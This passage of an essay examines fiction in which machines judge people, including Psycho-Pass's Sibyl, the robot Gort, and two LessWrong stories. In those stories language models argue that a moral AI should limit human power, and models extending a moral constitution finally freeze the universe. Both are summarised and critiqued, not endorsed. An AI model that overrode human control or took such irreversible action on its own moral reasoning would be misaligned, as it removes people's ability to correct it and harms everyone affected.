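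Sibyl consists of human brains taken from "asymptomatic criminals" like Makishima, whom it could not judge. The official argument is that their unusual minds make up for the system's weaknesses. Sibyl invites Makishima to join, and he refuses. Anime Feminist's *No Rest for the Wicked* objects that Sibyl contradicts its own principle when it excuses these criminals for what they have done because their brains are useful, while condemning other people for what they might do.

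As Siddiqui recounts, the villain of the second season, Kirito Kamui, complains that Sibyl can't judge itself. Surgery has given him body parts from many people, so the scanners can't read him either. With Akane's help, he gets a police gun pointed at Sibyl. Until then, Sibyl's low crime figures could hardly count in its favour, because it decided who was a criminal and had never examined itself.

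### Robots that punish acts

The robots in the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) have a much simpler job. Klaatu, an alien who looks human, lands in Washington with a robot called Gort to deliver a warning. In his closing speech, which Scientific American's *Reel Life* quotes, he says his people have built robot police who patrol the planets and act automatically "at the first sign of violence". He says humans can run Earth as they like, but if they threaten to carry their violence to other planets, the robots will burn Earth to a cinder.

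These robots assume less than Sibyl does, because they respond to what people do and so need no theory of character. They don't trick anybody, and Klaatu explains the rule in advance. They would be satisfied if everyone behaved well out of fear of the consequences, as Ben does.

Somebody still has to decide which acts count as violence. In Reactor's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2024), Kali Wallace questions the assumptions that everyone will define words like "threat" and "violence" the same way and that a universal ethical standard could be enforced without exception. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Day the Earth Stood Still, The* calls submission to such robots an authoritarian proposal for a supposedly liberal film.

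In the film, a nervous soldier shoots Klaatu soon after he lands. Under a strict rule, this is already a sign of violence, but a fair judge would consider the soldier's fear and ask why billions of other people should answer for what he did. Gort starts to destroy the army's weapons, but the wounded Klaatu stops him. When soldiers later shoot Klaatu dead, a woman named Helen stops Gort with a phrase Klaatu taught her. Humanity survives because Klaatu and then Helen manage to call off a robot that is supposed to act automatically.

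### Machines with higher standards

Klaatu's mercy is easy to understand, but in two stories from LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI, the machines' moral standard is harder to follow or check.

*Moral Reality Check (a short story)* is the first, by jessicata (2023), the forum name of Jessica Taylor. In the story, an AI company's language model has learned to predict what people write by treating their writing as a distorted version of some purer morality. An employee, Derek, strengthens this part of the model, and his colleague Janet questions the modified model. The model's moral standard comes largely from Kant and mainly requires that people not make special exceptions for themselves.

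The model doesn't need to test people because it has learned from so much of their writing. It tells Janet that people routinely break even their own laws, and that a highly moral AI would limit their power. It sees no need to kill them, but thinks they might die out anyway if AI systems outcompeted them for work and bought up the land.

Janet can't find the mistake, so she and Derek train a second model to criticise the first. One of its criticisms is that a person can consistently want something horrible, so consistency doesn't make an aim good. Another relies on the principle that people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. This principle matters for any test of character because a tester who holds people to a standard no human can reach will fail them all and learn nothing about how they differ.

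The critic adds that the concepts Derek strengthened may not be reason and morality. Janet is relieved until she notices that the critic's objections don't form a moral view of their own. She has now heard two fluent speeches and is no better able to choose between them than before.

In *The Simplest Good*, AI companies give their models a moral constitution and let them extend it through precedents, as judges do in common law. For years this goes well. The models refuse to lie, help cure cancer and reduce poverty, and end factory farming. Then they start to protect plants, because they consider even a 0.1% chance that plants suffer too high. They go on to protect cells in laboratory dishes, then silicon crystals, then subatomic particles. Finally, they conclude that existence itself is suffering and send out machines to freeze the universe.

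The argument about plants shows how such a standard would change verdicts on people. If each plant has a 0.1% chance of suffering as much as an animal, a field of a million wheat plants counts for as much as 1,000 suffering animals. A farmer who harvests one field would then do more harm than most people convicted of cruelty to animals. The models forgive humanity because people lived in more ignorant times. Ignorance can be a good excuse, but most people don't think harvesting crops was wrong.

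Each decision in the story resembles an earlier one that people had accepted, so an official who compared each new case only with the last might approve them all. Sarah Chen, a researcher in the story, concludes that the models had learned too simple a lesson from moral history. They had noticed that people kept widening the circle of those they cared about, but not that ethics also needs limits. One reader commented that such stories are tricky because it is hard to know whether the AI is mistaken. Another replied that people also have happy moments, and that increasing the share of those moments seemed a more sensible aim.

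### What the authors decide in advance

Each author takes some of the assumptions behind testing for granted so that the plot can work, and casts doubt on others.

| Story | What the plot takes for granted | What it casts doubt on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Human Touch* | One person's choice can represent humanity | Hypothetical dilemmas show what people would really do |
| *Ender's Game* | A game can reveal what a child is like | Testers may deceive people for a good cause |
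| *Project M, Round 17* | Character survives the loss of memory | Decent people would act well in a bad world |
| *Ex Machina* | Searches and facial expressions reveal character | People who judge character well will use the knowledge well |
| *Psycho-Pass* | Criminal tendencies usually show up in a scan | A calm mind is a harmless one |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | Robots can recognise aggression | People can keep the peace by themselves |
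| *Moral Reality Check* | A model could learn a purer morality from human writing | A more moral machine would be good for people |
| *The Simplest Good* | The models follow their precedents faithfully | A good standard stays good as machines extend it |

None of the fiction writers seriously doubts that people have a character to be found. Vranas's Frances, who is neither good nor bad nor in between, would make an awkward heroine because readers want to know whom to trust. The writers disagree much more about what goes wrong when a machine judges people. Sibyl misreads people, Nathan and Ava read Caleb correctly and betray him, and the models in *The Simplest Good* misjudge what matters.

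These plots are not evidence that a test can reveal what people are like. Caleb is a good man because Garland wrote him that way, and Nathan's reading of his searches is correct for the same reason. Garland could have kept the same searches and made Caleb a fraud. Viewers know that Sibyl is wrong about Makishima because the writers show him committing murder. A government that tested David could not check its result against a script.

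Writers have good reason to choose tests that go wrong, because a test that picked the right person would make a dull film. Fictional disasters therefore do not show that real tests usually fail.

A story can refute a claim that something must be true. If an engineer argued that a calm person can't be dangerous, a believable description of a calm murderer would show that a person can be both. The engineer would have to study real murderers to find out how often this happens.
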